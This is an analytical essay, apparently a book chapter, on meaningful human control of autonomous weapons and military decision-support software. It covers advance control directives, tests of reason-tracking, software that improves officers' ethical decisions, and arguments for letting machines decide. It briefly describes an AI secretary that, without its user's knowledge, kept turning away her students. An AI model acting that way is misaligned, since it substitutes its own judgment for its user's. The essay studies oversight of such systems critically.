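This is a sensible way to use an imperfect weapon, and soldiers already reason like this. Before throwing a grenade into a building, they have to consider who else might be inside, because the explosion can harm anyone there. However, it makes civilian lives depend on how much the commander knows about local conditions. Farmers often work through the night at harvest time, especially if rain is coming, so a commander who understood the weapon perfectly but knew nothing about farming could choose the week when it would endanger the most civilians. An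 enemy who worked out the rule could also shield tanks by parking them among combine harvesters.

Wood accepts that some risk will remain. If the weapon hits a bulldozer, a commander who knew this could happen was still in control and is responsible. Wood assumes that the people involved act in good faith. He rules out weapons that learn while deployed, because the person who set the limits would no longer know what they were limiting.

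Limits and tracking are less opposed than the thermostat example suggests. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. Baum and colleagues treat rules and boundaries that people set in advance as a way to make a system track distant reasons. On that view, a commander who keeps the anti-tank weapon away from farms makes it track a reason to spare farmers, even though nothing inside the weapon represents a farmer.

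### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Wood describes a weapon under control as one that extends its user's will. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so, each vehicle it destroys is one the soldier wanted destroyed. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered almost the same case, Brimstone's kill box, and found that a link between the operator and the target was missing.

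They disagree about what the soldier must have in mind. Wood's soldier has decided to destroy any armoured vehicles in the square, but has not decided about any particular one. That is probably enough to make the soldier responsible, because the soldier could hardly claim to be surprised when the weapon hit a tank in D-14. But such a general decision does not answer the objection from dignity. Wood replies that machines do not decide anything, which does not show that any person decided to kill these particular crews.

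Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people offload their will. His main example is decision-support software. The software's recommendation comes first and shapes everything that follows, so an analyst may come to approve strikes by reflex, like the operator with the button in the American argument. In Wood's view, such an analyst no longer makes moral choices and is only a part of the machine. An autonomous weapon that nobody supervises could then be under firmer human control than a system in which a person approves every strike.

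Wood may well be right about that analyst, but he goes further and calls the contrast a difference in kind, because the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance. In practice, a hurried commander might accept the factory settings and a search area that planning software proposed, and would then be offloading judgment just as the analyst does. Wood concedes that good design and training can make decision-support software extend its user's will. By the same reasoning, poor training can make an autonomous weapon replace that will. Whether a system extends or replaces its user's will depends on how people use it, and it would take evidence about their behaviour to show which is happening.

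### Writing the limits down

Limits that exist only in a commander's head are hard to check. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording them in an advance control directive, a document that a commander would sign before sending an autonomous system out of contact. Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

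Her proposal is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow or so slowly that their attention drifts. The commander would prepare by running the system in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. In the simulation, they would slow down a fast cyber defence and speed up a long undersea patrol so that they could judge both at a human pace.

The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it is fit for, and the missions and settings the commander authorises. It would also set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The remaining entries would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep for later review. For Wood's anti-tank weapon, the directive would list mistaking bulldozers for tanks as a weakness and specify the authorised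 area and hours. If the weapon destroyed a tractor, investigators could see whether the commander had known about the weakness and what the commander had done about it.

A signed directive would be useful evidence for tracing, provided the signer was properly informed. Devitt notes that misleading or insufficient information undermines a patient's consent, and she applies the same standard to commanders. Somebody who signs after seeing only part of the relevant information has not really taken responsibility. She argues that justified autonomous weapons should have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. Her less controversial examples include robots that search collapsed mines and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

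Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record. She cites extensive evidence that they often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. She suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and they will keep to what was agreed. But a weapon would also carry on with its instructions in a situation nobody had imagined, where a relative at a patient's bedside might realise this and ask what the patient would have wanted.

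Others would give the machine more freedom to interpret its orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) credits Devitt with introducing the term in its title, but bases its version on the military practice of mission command. A commander states the mission's purpose and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The paper proposes that autonomous systems operate within the commander's intent in a similar way, partly because an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on.

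Devitt expects orders to machines to be more detailed than orders to soldiers, with many more options and conditions spelled out. Her approach seems safer for weapons. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that uncertainty on the battlefield makes machines less effective and that broad missions require an understanding of context. An investigator can also establish more easily whether a weapon left its permitted area than whether it acted as someone intended.

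### How to show that a system tracks reasons

If tracking has to be demonstrable, it must be testable, and Nozick's conditions suggest a way to test it. Testers could stage pairs of scenes that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as a lorry carrying troops and the same lorry carrying refugees, and check that the weapon holds fire in the second. They could also change something irrelevant, like the snow behind the husky, and check that the weapon's behaviour stays the same. Over many pairs, they could count how often the weapon misses a relevant change and how often it reacts to an irrelevant one.

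However, nobody has said how many errors would be too many. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that there must be a reasonable threshold, which may vary with the purpose, but they do not set one. An enemy would also look for situations that the testers had not thought of. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a tank crew whose video feed the enemy has replaced with a false one. The false feed shows civilians in front of a building, and by coincidence there are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, but they would have believed it even if the street had been empty. A weapon that relied on such a feed could do well in every test where the feed was genuine and still fail to track the facts in combat.

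Agreeing on the right answers is harder still. Most experts would agree about the lorry full of refugees, but a test needs correct answers to mark against, and Article 36 argued that no formula supplies them for proportionality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the underlying norms.

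Researchers have made more progress with cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes earlier work that made the condition more concrete. A partly automated car meets it if its behaviour fits the driver's reasons at several levels, from obeying traffic rules and getting home to overtaking and steering. For example, if the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way the driver considers smooth. Other researchers have expressed this in numbers for use in vehicle control. But a driver can rate hundreds of lane changes, and traffic law settles many of the moral questions in advance. With weapons, there are far fewer occasions to learn from, and fewer of the moral questions are settled.

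For AI systems in general, *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the properties that would put tracking and tracing into practice. Recent work still defines control very broadly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies the idea to drone swarms in crisis management, treats control as a property of people and technology together, through design, training, deployment and review. This is faithful to the original theory, but testers cannot put an entire organisation on a range as they can a drone.

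Wood's limits are much easier to verify because engineers can test them without first settling any moral question. They can measure whether a weapon stays inside its area, whether it shuts down on time, and how often it mistakes a bulldozer for a tank. Such tests would show that the limits work, but not that the commander chose the right ones. To judge that choice, investigators would need something like Devitt's directive and an independent account of what the commander could have known.

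### When circumstances change after launch

Devitt's 2021 chapter also describes a child who walks into a building after someone has launched a weapon at it. She writes that for most of history, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, as long as those who fired did their best with what they knew. She compares those who fired to an expert archer who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting and cannot influence the arrow after that. Similarly, Wood does not think a shooter lacks control just because circumstances can change while the bullet is in the air.

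But a bullet is in the air for a second or so, while a Harpy NG can search for nine hours. Over nine hours, something important will quite predictably change, even if nobody can predict that a particular child will enter a particular building. Wood agrees that users will probably need more extensive precautions as the time between release and impact grows, but he denies that distance or time can by itself undermine control. He never says when precautions would stop being enough. His requirement of reasonable foresight implies that the weapon should stop searching when the commander's information is no longer reliable, which might take hours in an empty desert but only minutes beside a busy road.

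The tracking condition favours a weapon that can react. A missile that detected the child and turned away would be doing what its commander would have wanted. Devitt asks whether a missile that did this by itself would still be under meaningful human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account it could be, and Wood could treat the instruction to abort as one more limit. In Devitt's next case, the weapon compares the harm from hitting one corner of the building with the harm from hitting another, and picks a corner faster than a person could think. This case is more difficult because the weapon must weigh one group of people against another, whereas aborting only requires it to detect that something is wrong.

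The legal duty to call off an attack applies only once it is apparent that the attack would be unlawful. When nobody is watching and the weapon reports nothing, a change in the situation cannot become apparent. A commander who chose a weapon without a communications link could then never breach this duty, however badly the situation had changed. Limits set in advance do not solve this problem, although strict ones make it less likely to matter.

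Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that turns down meetings, each time for a good reason, until its user discovers that it has mostly been turning away her students. They recommend that users review what such a system has done and revise its instructions. They also recommend specifying triggers in advance that make the system hand a decision back to a person, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or too much uncertainty. Review is a good way to improve a secretary, but a weapon would have to depend mainly on the triggers, because review comes too late for the people the weapon has already hit.

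Devitt proposes something similar. A system under a directive would compare its sensor data with the scenarios its commander had planned for, and she suggests that a drone that loses its outside sources of confirmation may have to withdraw. Withdrawal would have to be the default, because the enemy may have jammed the link the weapon would use to request help. Like the Pentagon's rule on breaking off, though, this covers only errors the weapon can detect. Wood's anti-tank weapon would not request help with a bulldozer, because the bulldozer looks like a tank on its sensors. Unless the weapon carries a better sensor, the bulldozer driver's safety depends on the area and hours the commander chose before launch.

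## Systems that help people make better ethical decisions

Planning software could help a commander choose the area and hours of operation for an anti-tank weapon sent into farmland. It might warn that the harvest has begun, or prompt the commander to explain why they expect the fields to be empty.

A stricter definition of meaningful human control could require this kind of help. Under this "improvement standard", people would meaningfully control a system only if it led them to make better ethical decisions than they would without it. The standard fits decision-support systems best, because people use them while they are still deciding. An autonomous weapon could meet it only through the decisions people make beforehand, such as whether to switch on a Phalanx.

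### Where the idea comes from

None of the well-known definitions of meaningful human control requires a system to improve people's ethical decisions. Several require an informed user, such as Devitt's, which says operators must know that a system is reliable and suits the context. Hepworth and colleagues define control broadly as a supervisory relationship in which a person oversees a system directly and can intervene. Someone could meet both conditions without making any better decisions than before.

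*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) lists five purposes, and it also leaves out better human decisions. Safety comes closest, but a machine that made fewer mistakes by itself would serve that purpose just as well. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) repeats Davidovic's list, describes all five purposes as important for military AI, and does not add a sixth.

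The improvement standard therefore has to be put together from several lines of work. In an early one, on interfaces, Asaro (2009) observed in *Modeling the moral user* that the design of any remotely operated weapon has significant implications for its users' ethical decisions. If so, designers already influence those decisions and might as well try to improve them.

The closest thing to a definition is in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They count a decision as moral if it affects human values such as physical safety, privacy or freedom, even if the decision is to do nothing. Meaningful human control then implies that "humans are enabled to make all moral decisions" and that machines make none.

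The word "enabled" is important because it requires that a person have enough time, information and awareness of the situation. They compare a person who lacks these with the driver of an automated car that suddenly hands back control in difficult traffic. The driver was never really in control but takes the blame for a design fault.

But a rested officer with plenty of time and a clear understanding of the situation may still choose badly. The TNO definition covers the conditions in which people decide, and the improvement standard adds a test of the decisions themselves.

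Another part of the definition is a problem for any kind of machine adviser, because it rules out autonomous machine behaviour that "influences the decision's outcome". Read literally, this would bar software from marking civilians on a map if the mark might change somebody's mind, even though that is the purpose of marking them. A narrower reading is that a machine may not alter what happens once a person has decided. This would allow advisers, and it would fit the TNO researchers' example of a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision that people made before launch. Still, van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that software which sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead to the use of force further down the chain, so a label can largely determine what people decide.

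*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* most closely links meaningful human control with better ethical decisions. It proposes decision-support software that can reflect on its own workings and respond to human values and social norms, and argues that this would both increase meaningful human control and strengthen human moral reasoning. It presents these as two benefits of one design and does not define either in terms of the other.

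### Four meanings of "better"

The TNO chapter retells a situation in Afghanistan that an American colonel described. Taliban fighters are shooting at his soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. There may be families inside, or people the Taliban are holding, or nobody. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw and leave it to the enemy, and each choice puts different people at risk.

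Software could improve the officer's decision in at least four senses, and each needs its own test.

| Sense of "better" | What the software might do | What testers would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Better informed | Show signs of people inside the building | What officers know about who is there |
| Better reasoned | Ask why the officer thinks it is empty | Whether decisions respond to the facts that matter |
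| Closer to the law | Flag a possible breach before the strike | Unlawful strikes approved, and lawful ones refused |
| Better in outcome | Rank the three options by expected harm | Deaths, injuries and mission results in a simulation |

In every row the comparison is with the same people working without the software. Testers can give each officer two matched sets of cases in random order, one with the software and one without. But an officer who learns something from the software will carry it into later unaided cases, which makes the software look less useful than it is. Testers can avoid this by using separate groups, but they then need more officers because some people are better at the task than others. They also need to include cases in which the software is wrong, because otherwise the test shows only that following good advice helps.

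### Showing who is in the building

The least controversial way to improve ethical decisions is to give people better information. An officer who does not know that a family is on the second floor of a building cannot take them into account. Software could combine thermal images with drone footage of people who entered the building and did not leave, and mark the floors where somebody may be.

Parts of such systems already exist. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radar and other sensors. Palantir claims that the product can notify users automatically when the data match rules they have set. An army could set a rule to alert it to civilians near a target as easily as one to alert it to a column of tanks.

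Knowing where people are may not be enough, however. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) argue that an operator's awareness of a situation should include moral awareness, an idea they take from the psychologist James Rest. It means seeing which actions are possible, whom each would affect and how those people would regard the effects on their welfare. A map with a dot for every heat source shows part of this. The officer would also need to see that withdrawing would leave the neighbours living under the Taliban, and no sensor can measure how they feel about that compared with an air strike.

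Researchers can test whether a system gives an officer better information by stopping a simulation halfway, blanking the screen, and asking how many civilians are present, where they are and how sure the officer is. The last question matters because a display that makes people confident that an occupied building is empty is worse than no display. But the test measures only knowledge, so an officer could answer every question correctly and still order an air strike.

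The way software presents a fact can also influence the decision. "Probably empty" and "one chance in five that a family is inside" may describe the same estimate, but they can lead people to different choices. Wood and colleagues count such framing effects among the basic problems of decision-support systems, along with automation bias and action bias (the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing).

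Every display frames the decision, including a paper map that leaves out civilians. Designers can at least measure the effect by giving similar officers the same facts in two different wordings and checking whether their decisions differ. If they do, the display could show both wordings.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI-enabled military systems narrow the moral agency of the people who work with them, an objection that better wording would not resolve. The operator sees the world in the software's categories and at its pace, and the people on the ground appear as objects to sort. The screen has no place for questions such as whether the unit should be fighting in that street at all. An officer might then know more about every item on display but have less room for moral judgment than before.

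Her argument shows a gap in the test of knowledge, which covers only what designers thought to include. But an officer under fire from a roof has little room for reflection even without software, so showing that software reduces reflection requires a comparison. Testers could include cases where the best response is not on the screen. If the display lists an air strike and a ground assault, but the wisest choice is to wait for dark, they can count how many officers think of waiting with the software and how many without it.

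### Asking for reasons

The most ambitious proposal for improving people's moral reasoning is an artificial moral adviser, which was not designed for war. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed it in 2015, and Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea in 2018. According to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), the software would constantly monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings, and warn of likely biases or suggest the best course of action. It would start from the user's stated values and work out what they implied, using more information and processing power than any human expert has.

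Suppose an officer has told such an adviser that they would never risk a child's life to kill a low-ranking fighter. During the fight over the apartment building, the adviser reports that a drone filmed a child at a window that morning, that the men on the roof appear to be local recruits, and that the officer has been awake for 26 hours. The officer may have known each of these facts but failed to connect them.

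Starting from the user's own values is meant to answer the objection that somebody must choose the ethics built into the software. This works fairly well for a private person deciding what to buy or whom to help. It works less well in an army, because the software would help a callous officer apply callous values more consistently. An army would have to start from the law and the rules of engagement and let personal values count only where those leave a choice, so the institution would be choosing most of the ethics.

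The manufacturer would also influence the adviser's recommendations, perhaps without telling anyone. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners, and that biases can also get in by accident. They suggest certification, which Norway has begun to use for automated financial advice, and they want every recommendation to come with a detailed justification. Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed consulting a pool of moral experts to program the adviser, and Erler and Müller think the same experts could help design the certificate. These safeguards are sensible for a consumer product, but the ministry that certified a military adviser might well be the one that had ordered it, and the enemy civilians whose lives depended on it would have no say.

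Another reply is to build software that asks questions and gives no advice. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a moral AI of this kind, modelled on Socrates, that would push its user to think more carefully. Researchers have also proposed "reflection machines" for medicine, which question a doctor about a decision instead of suggesting one. In Afghanistan, such a system might ask the officer what signs to expect if a family were in the building, and whether anyone had looked for them.

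Designers of a system that asks questions do not have to program the right answer, and the user has to do the thinking. But whoever picks the questions still influences the decision. A system that always asks about civilians and never about the soldiers pinned down in the street steers the user much as a recommendation would. Questions also take time that a unit under fire may not have, so they are better suited to planning, such as when a commander is setting the area that an autonomous weapon will search.

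Better written reasons from officers might not show better reasoning, even if independent judges mark them without knowing who used the software, because people are good at inventing reasons. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that supports developing autonomous weapons under legal review, remarks that people who have to justify a moral choice produce after-the-fact rationalizations. Practice with software that questions officers might only make their rationalizations more polished.

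A better test measures what people do. Testers can reuse the paired scenes that would show whether a weapon tracks moral reasons, but test the officer and the software together. For example, laundry on the balcony should affect the officer's decision, but the name of the village should not.

### When moral skill decays

A calculator helps people multiply correctly without making them better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use this example to distinguish tools that improve a result from enhancements that change the person. Both meet the improvement standard as it stands, so an officer who decided well only while the software was running would count as improved.

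In 2013, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, warned of the moral deskilling of the military. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire moral skill much as they acquire a craft, by practising in real situations until they judge well. Soldiers who leave difficult cases to machines get less practice, so they may lack judgment when they most need it, for instance when an enemy has jammed the network or the software is plainly wrong.

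Sigurd Hovd, another philosopher, also thinks that technology can cause ethical deskilling, but he criticises Vallor for looking for it in individual character. On his account, a soldier's professional virtues depend partly on roles, procedures and equipment, so the institution's abilities are what is most likely to be lost. An army might, for example, disband the team that studies civilian harm because software now produces the estimates. The officers would be as conscientious as before, but nobody would be left who could tell if the estimates were wrong.

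Deskilling also inflates the software's measured benefit. Suppose officers judge 80 out of 100 test cases well alone and 85 with the software. A year later they manage 70 alone and 83 with it. The apparent benefit has grown from 5 cases to 13, although the officers are now worse at the task both with and without the software. To avoid this, testers should compare users' scores with those of officers who have never relied on the software, or with the users' own scores from before they started using it.

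Armies could also limit the loss by making officers practise without help, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. Vallor herself accepts that technology might improve moral skills as well as erode them. Software that asks users questions looks more promising here than software that gives them answers, because users keep practising. That is a reasonable guess about how people learn, but confirming it would require testing users months later with the software switched off.

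### Flagging a breach

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone furthest in designing software around the laws of war. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) starts from the observation that people are increasingly removed from the decisions of autonomous systems, so somebody must ensure that the machines adhere to moral standards. Arkin's main design is for robots that fire by themselves, but two of its components could also help a human decision-maker.

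The first, usually called the ethical governor, can block a robot from firing. Programmers load it with the relevant law and the mission's rules of engagement, including the coordinates of places like hospitals and schools. Before the robot fires, the governor checks the attack against all of these. It blocks the attack if any check fails or if the robot cannot identify the target with enough certainty. A human operator can override the block.

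The second device is a warning, which reminds an operator who wants to go ahead that the attack may be a war crime. This comes closer to the improvement standard than the block does. If the system blocks an officer's order to strike a clinic, the clinic survives, but the officer's judgment does not improve. A warning that explains why the strike may be a crime gives the officer a chance to see the mistake and change the order.

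The essay defending autonomous systems applies Arkin's design to the American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It argues that a drone built on this design would not have fired at the hospital by itself, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates. This assumes that somebody had loaded them, and the American military's own investigation found that the aircrew had taken off without the list of protected sites. Software can repeat a warning that people have prepared, but that warning may be missing on rushed missions, when the crew needs it most.

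Some legal rules are easier to encode in software than others. Protected buildings have known locations, and a red cross on a roof is large and easy to recognise, but proportionality is poorly suited to encoding because it has no formula. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* concedes that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and suggests adding systems that learn moral habits from experience. Arkin objects that such a system could not explain its choices and that an operator could not reliably predict them. His objection is particularly strong for a system that advises an officer, because the officer cannot check the reasoning behind a warning that comes without an explanation.

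If a system flags only clear breaches, officers may come to treat the absence of a warning as permission. The apartment building has no emblem and no entry in any database, so the screen stays blank. The blank screen means only that the software has found no breach of the rules it can check. It has not assessed the hardest legal question, which is whether the harm to anyone inside would be excessive. A designer could reduce the risk by having the system list what it has not assessed, starting with that question.

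To measure whether software improves officers' legal decisions, testers could ask several military lawyers to judge independently whether each strike in a set of cases would be lawful. The testers would then count how many unlawful strikes officers approved, and how many lawful ones they refused, with and without the software. Both counts are needed because a system that flagged every strike would prevent all the unlawful ones but also leave soldiers under fire without support they were entitled to. Cases where the lawyers disagreed should be listed separately, since they have no agreed answer.

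### Ranking the options

Software that ranks options by their results promises the most and has to assume the most. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, describe how it might work for a commander who wants to explore far more possibilities than a person could examine. People would take part at the beginning and the end:

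1. The commander approves a set of ethical measures, such as harm to civilians or risk to the troops, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A simulation tries every course of action in many different situations and scores it on each measure.
3. Software decides how much weight each measure gets and combines the scores.
4. The commander chooses from the few options that remain, and also considers any principle that nobody managed to turn into a number.

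The paper assumes that good measures already exist and concentrates on how to weight them. Its main idea is that a measure is informative if it varies across scenarios. If casualties are high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision, so the software should give them less weight.

This makes some sense as a way of choosing between options. If every plan kills about thirty civilians, the death toll gives the commander no reason to prefer one plan over another. But it may be an excellent reason to reject them all, and a system that plays it down makes that conclusion harder to reach. A worse problem is that the weights depend on how much outcomes vary between situations within a single plan. Suppose an air strike reliably kills twenty civilians and a ground assault reliably kills two. Neither figure varies much from one simulated situation to the next, so by the paper's reasoning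 casualties deserve little weight, although they are the biggest difference between the plans.

Another problem is that the first of the paper's three formulas gives the most weight to measures whose variance is similar across all plans, although Akay and colleagues say such measures should not receive a high weight. For each measure, the formula calculates each plan's share of the total variance. It then calculates the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log₂ p, which is highest when the shares are equal, and weights the measures in proportion to their entropy. Suppose the air strike and the assault are compared on civilian harm and delay. Civilian harm has a variance of 0.07 under the air strike and 0.01 under the assault, so its entropy is about 0.54. Delay has a variance of 0.04 under both, so its entropy is 1. Civilian harm then gets 35 per cent of the weight and delay gets 65 per cent.

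They would answer that the commander has approved the scales beforehand and makes the final choice. Both are real safeguards, but the commander sees only the remaining options and is unlikely to notice that a weighting rule eliminated a plan that would have spared more people. The objection about who chooses the ethics also applies to this rule, though few officers would think of it as an ethical choice. At a minimum, the software should show whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

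Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, propose that the person decide first, reversing the usual arrangement in which the AI decides and a person may correct it. The AI would supply information without recommending anything, and would step in only if it detected signs of stress or a clear mistake. They propose this partly because, in their own experiment, people found a computer pilot's failures harder to predict than a human pilot's.

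Their example is a drone, apparently carrying a bomb, on its way to a full sports stadium. Defenders can bring it down with nets, but the bomb will probably explode where it lands. In the usual arrangement, the AI picks a park because few people are there, and a hurried supervisor agrees. But a kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die. In the reversed arrangement, the operator looks at who is in the park and picks another place, where more people are likely to die. The AI recommends the park instead, and the operator makes the final decision.

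Christen and colleagues use the case to show persuasively that responsibility is clearer when the person goes first, but the case does not show that the decision is better. More people may die, and the software contributes only an argument for the choice that would kill the children. Before one result can be called an improvement, a ranking must settle whether it is right to spare children when a greater number of adults would die instead.

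They also list conditions that designers would have to meet first. The AI must predict human mistakes at least as well as other people do. There must be a protocol for who is responsible for what after the AI intervenes. Its messages must not add to the stress they are supposed to relieve. If the AI can veto a decision, someone must decide when a person may override the veto.

Researchers can measure outcomes in a simulation, where they know who was in each building, as long as they decide beforehand what to count. After a real battle, nobody can know what the same officers would have done without the software. Reporting civilian deaths, troop losses and mission success separately would be more honest than combining them into one score, because people disagree about how to weigh them against each other.

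### Whether improvement amounts to control

How much people can improve depends on where they start. A reckless unit might make ten unlawful strikes in every hundred before it gets the software and eight afterwards, while a careful unit makes none before or after. If improvement defined meaningful human control, we would wrongly conclude that only the reckless unit had it. The standard therefore needs a minimum that everyone must reach. Even then, it works better as a condition for introducing software than as a definition of control.

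Decisions can also improve when people have less control. A governor that no operator could override might prevent many crimes by taking a choice away from the commander. Software could also help a commander plan an excellent mission for a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, so a system could improve decisions without satisfying someone who demands operator oversight.

How much the person matters depends on what "better" means. *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, which Enemark submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry, describes a debate between people who expect autonomous weapons to produce ethically better outcomes and people who insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons sufficiently. The improvement standard seems to offer both sides something, since a person still decides and the results get better. The standard is fairly coherent if "better" means better informed or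 better reasoned, because someone has to have the information and do the reasoning. If only outcomes count, the person's role is much less secure. Software might come to rank the options so well that officers got worse results whenever they departed from its first choice, and on that view there would then be no reason to keep asking them.

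## The case for letting machines decide

Some lawyers and philosophers think that leaving the final decision to a human can make an attack worse. Kevin Jon Heller set out the case at length in 2023 in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, argues that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

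In Heller's view, a weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have written, so when it kills someone, the people who chose those rules, not the machine, have decided to kill. Wood largely agrees. The dispute is then about whether people should decide beforehand, when they have time to think and test, or in combat, when they may be tired and afraid. Heller wants them to decide beforehand, and would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which shifts the emphasis from supervising a weapon to approving it.

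### The soldier critics have in mind

Critics often say that machines cannot follow the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller replies that these critics are comparing machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger in check and always acts on the result. His own argument runs as follows:

1. A machine does not have to obey the law perfectly. It has to do at least as well as real soldiers.
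2. Much of the law only requires an attacker to recognise objects and outward behaviour, which machines do well.
3. Some cases do require an understanding of other people, but soldiers in combat often misread them, and training does little to help.
4. Sensors and software keep improving, while human psychology stays as it is, so machines will overtake soldiers.

Heller adds that armed forces would then have a legal duty to use such weapons wherever doing so would spare civilians, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare them. Even Heyns, the UN rapporteur who wanted people to keep meaningful control, wrote that if machines could comply better than people, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them".

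Critics say a machine cannot recognise surrender because it cannot read intentions. Heller answers that the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses the intention to surrender, usually through a familiar sign such as raised hands or a white flag. Someone who has privately given up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. False surrenders would fool a machine, but they fool people too, and Heller reasons that nobody would still attempt them if they never worked. His account works less well for the wounded, who may be unable to give any signal.

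Human Rights Watch had offered a harder case, in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. The group argued that a person would see a game, but a machine might classify them as two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller answers that telling a toy from a rifle is a matter of object recognition, and that software might understand the mother's words when a foreign soldier would not. He concedes that if the toys look real and she shouts nothing helpful, a person would be better at recognising play.

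Heller then makes the soldier more realistic. The soldier is now a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend killed. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake, which could kill the boys.

### How soldiers judge under stress

Heller supports this with decades of psychological research. In a study of Norwegian military cadets who had barely slept, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. In another experiment, anxious police officers shot nearly one in five suspects who were trying to surrender, and made almost twice as many errors as calm officers. A simulation of combat stress impaired the mental performance of American Rangers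 and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have.

People also misjudge what they see even when they are not exhausted or afraid. American cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Patriot air-defence operators made different decisions about the same aircraft depending on the order in which information arrived, because a misleading early clue outweighed accurate later ones. Before attacking the hospital in Kunduz, American forces took an arch on the building as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region.

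Heller finds little evidence that better training, which Noel Sharkey has proposed, reduces these biases. In a simulation of a warship's air defences, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. An American army study of remedies, such as making soldiers consider the opposite of what they are about to do, concluded that such techniques take time that people in combat may not have.

This is strong evidence against the idealised soldier, but much of it concerns frightened people with rifles. Under meaningful human control, the person in charge might instead be an officer at a screen, far from the fighting. Most of the research on fear does not apply to that officer, though the Patriot finding does. Other experiments have measured how often such people make mistakes when a machine advises them.

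### Keeping a person in the loop for safety's sake

Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues more narrowly that if tests show a system makes fewer mistakes without a person in the loop, keeping one there for safety is hard to justify. This argument does not depend on Heller's forecast.

Her main example is CODE, an American programme for groups of drones that work under one supervisor. The supervisor draws the area to search, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. Despite this apparent control, the supervisor may add delay or error instead of a useful check if they can't follow what hundreds of drones are doing as they share information and change their behaviour.

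Davidovic also argues that testing can make oversight illusory, even when the operator has plenty of time. Engineers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct identifications, the engineers change the display or the training. She imagines operators who distrust the software whenever something that looks like a school bus appears beside the target. The engineers remove the misleading detail, and the operators' results improve. After enough changes like this, operators may find it hard to do anything but agree with the machine.

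Whether that happens depends on the test cases. If the software is wrong in a fair number of them, the engineers must also design a display that helps people refuse. Developers try to make software that is seldom wrong, so somebody has to add errors to the tests on purpose.

Davidovic's third argument is moral. An operator might attack a particular man because he is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base, or might set an automatic defence to fire at anyone who fits that description. She sees no significant moral difference between the two, as long as the information is equally good. But an operator watching the man may notice that he has thrown the launcher away, while the automatic defence will respond to this only if its designers thought of it.

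Davidovic shares the campaigners' aim of preventing unnecessary deaths, and worries that "pretend human control" will distract people from better ways to achieve it. She does not want armies to automate everything they can. In some cases, such as robots that hunt people by facial recognition, she thinks the answer may be not to use AI at all.

### A forecast and the evidence so far

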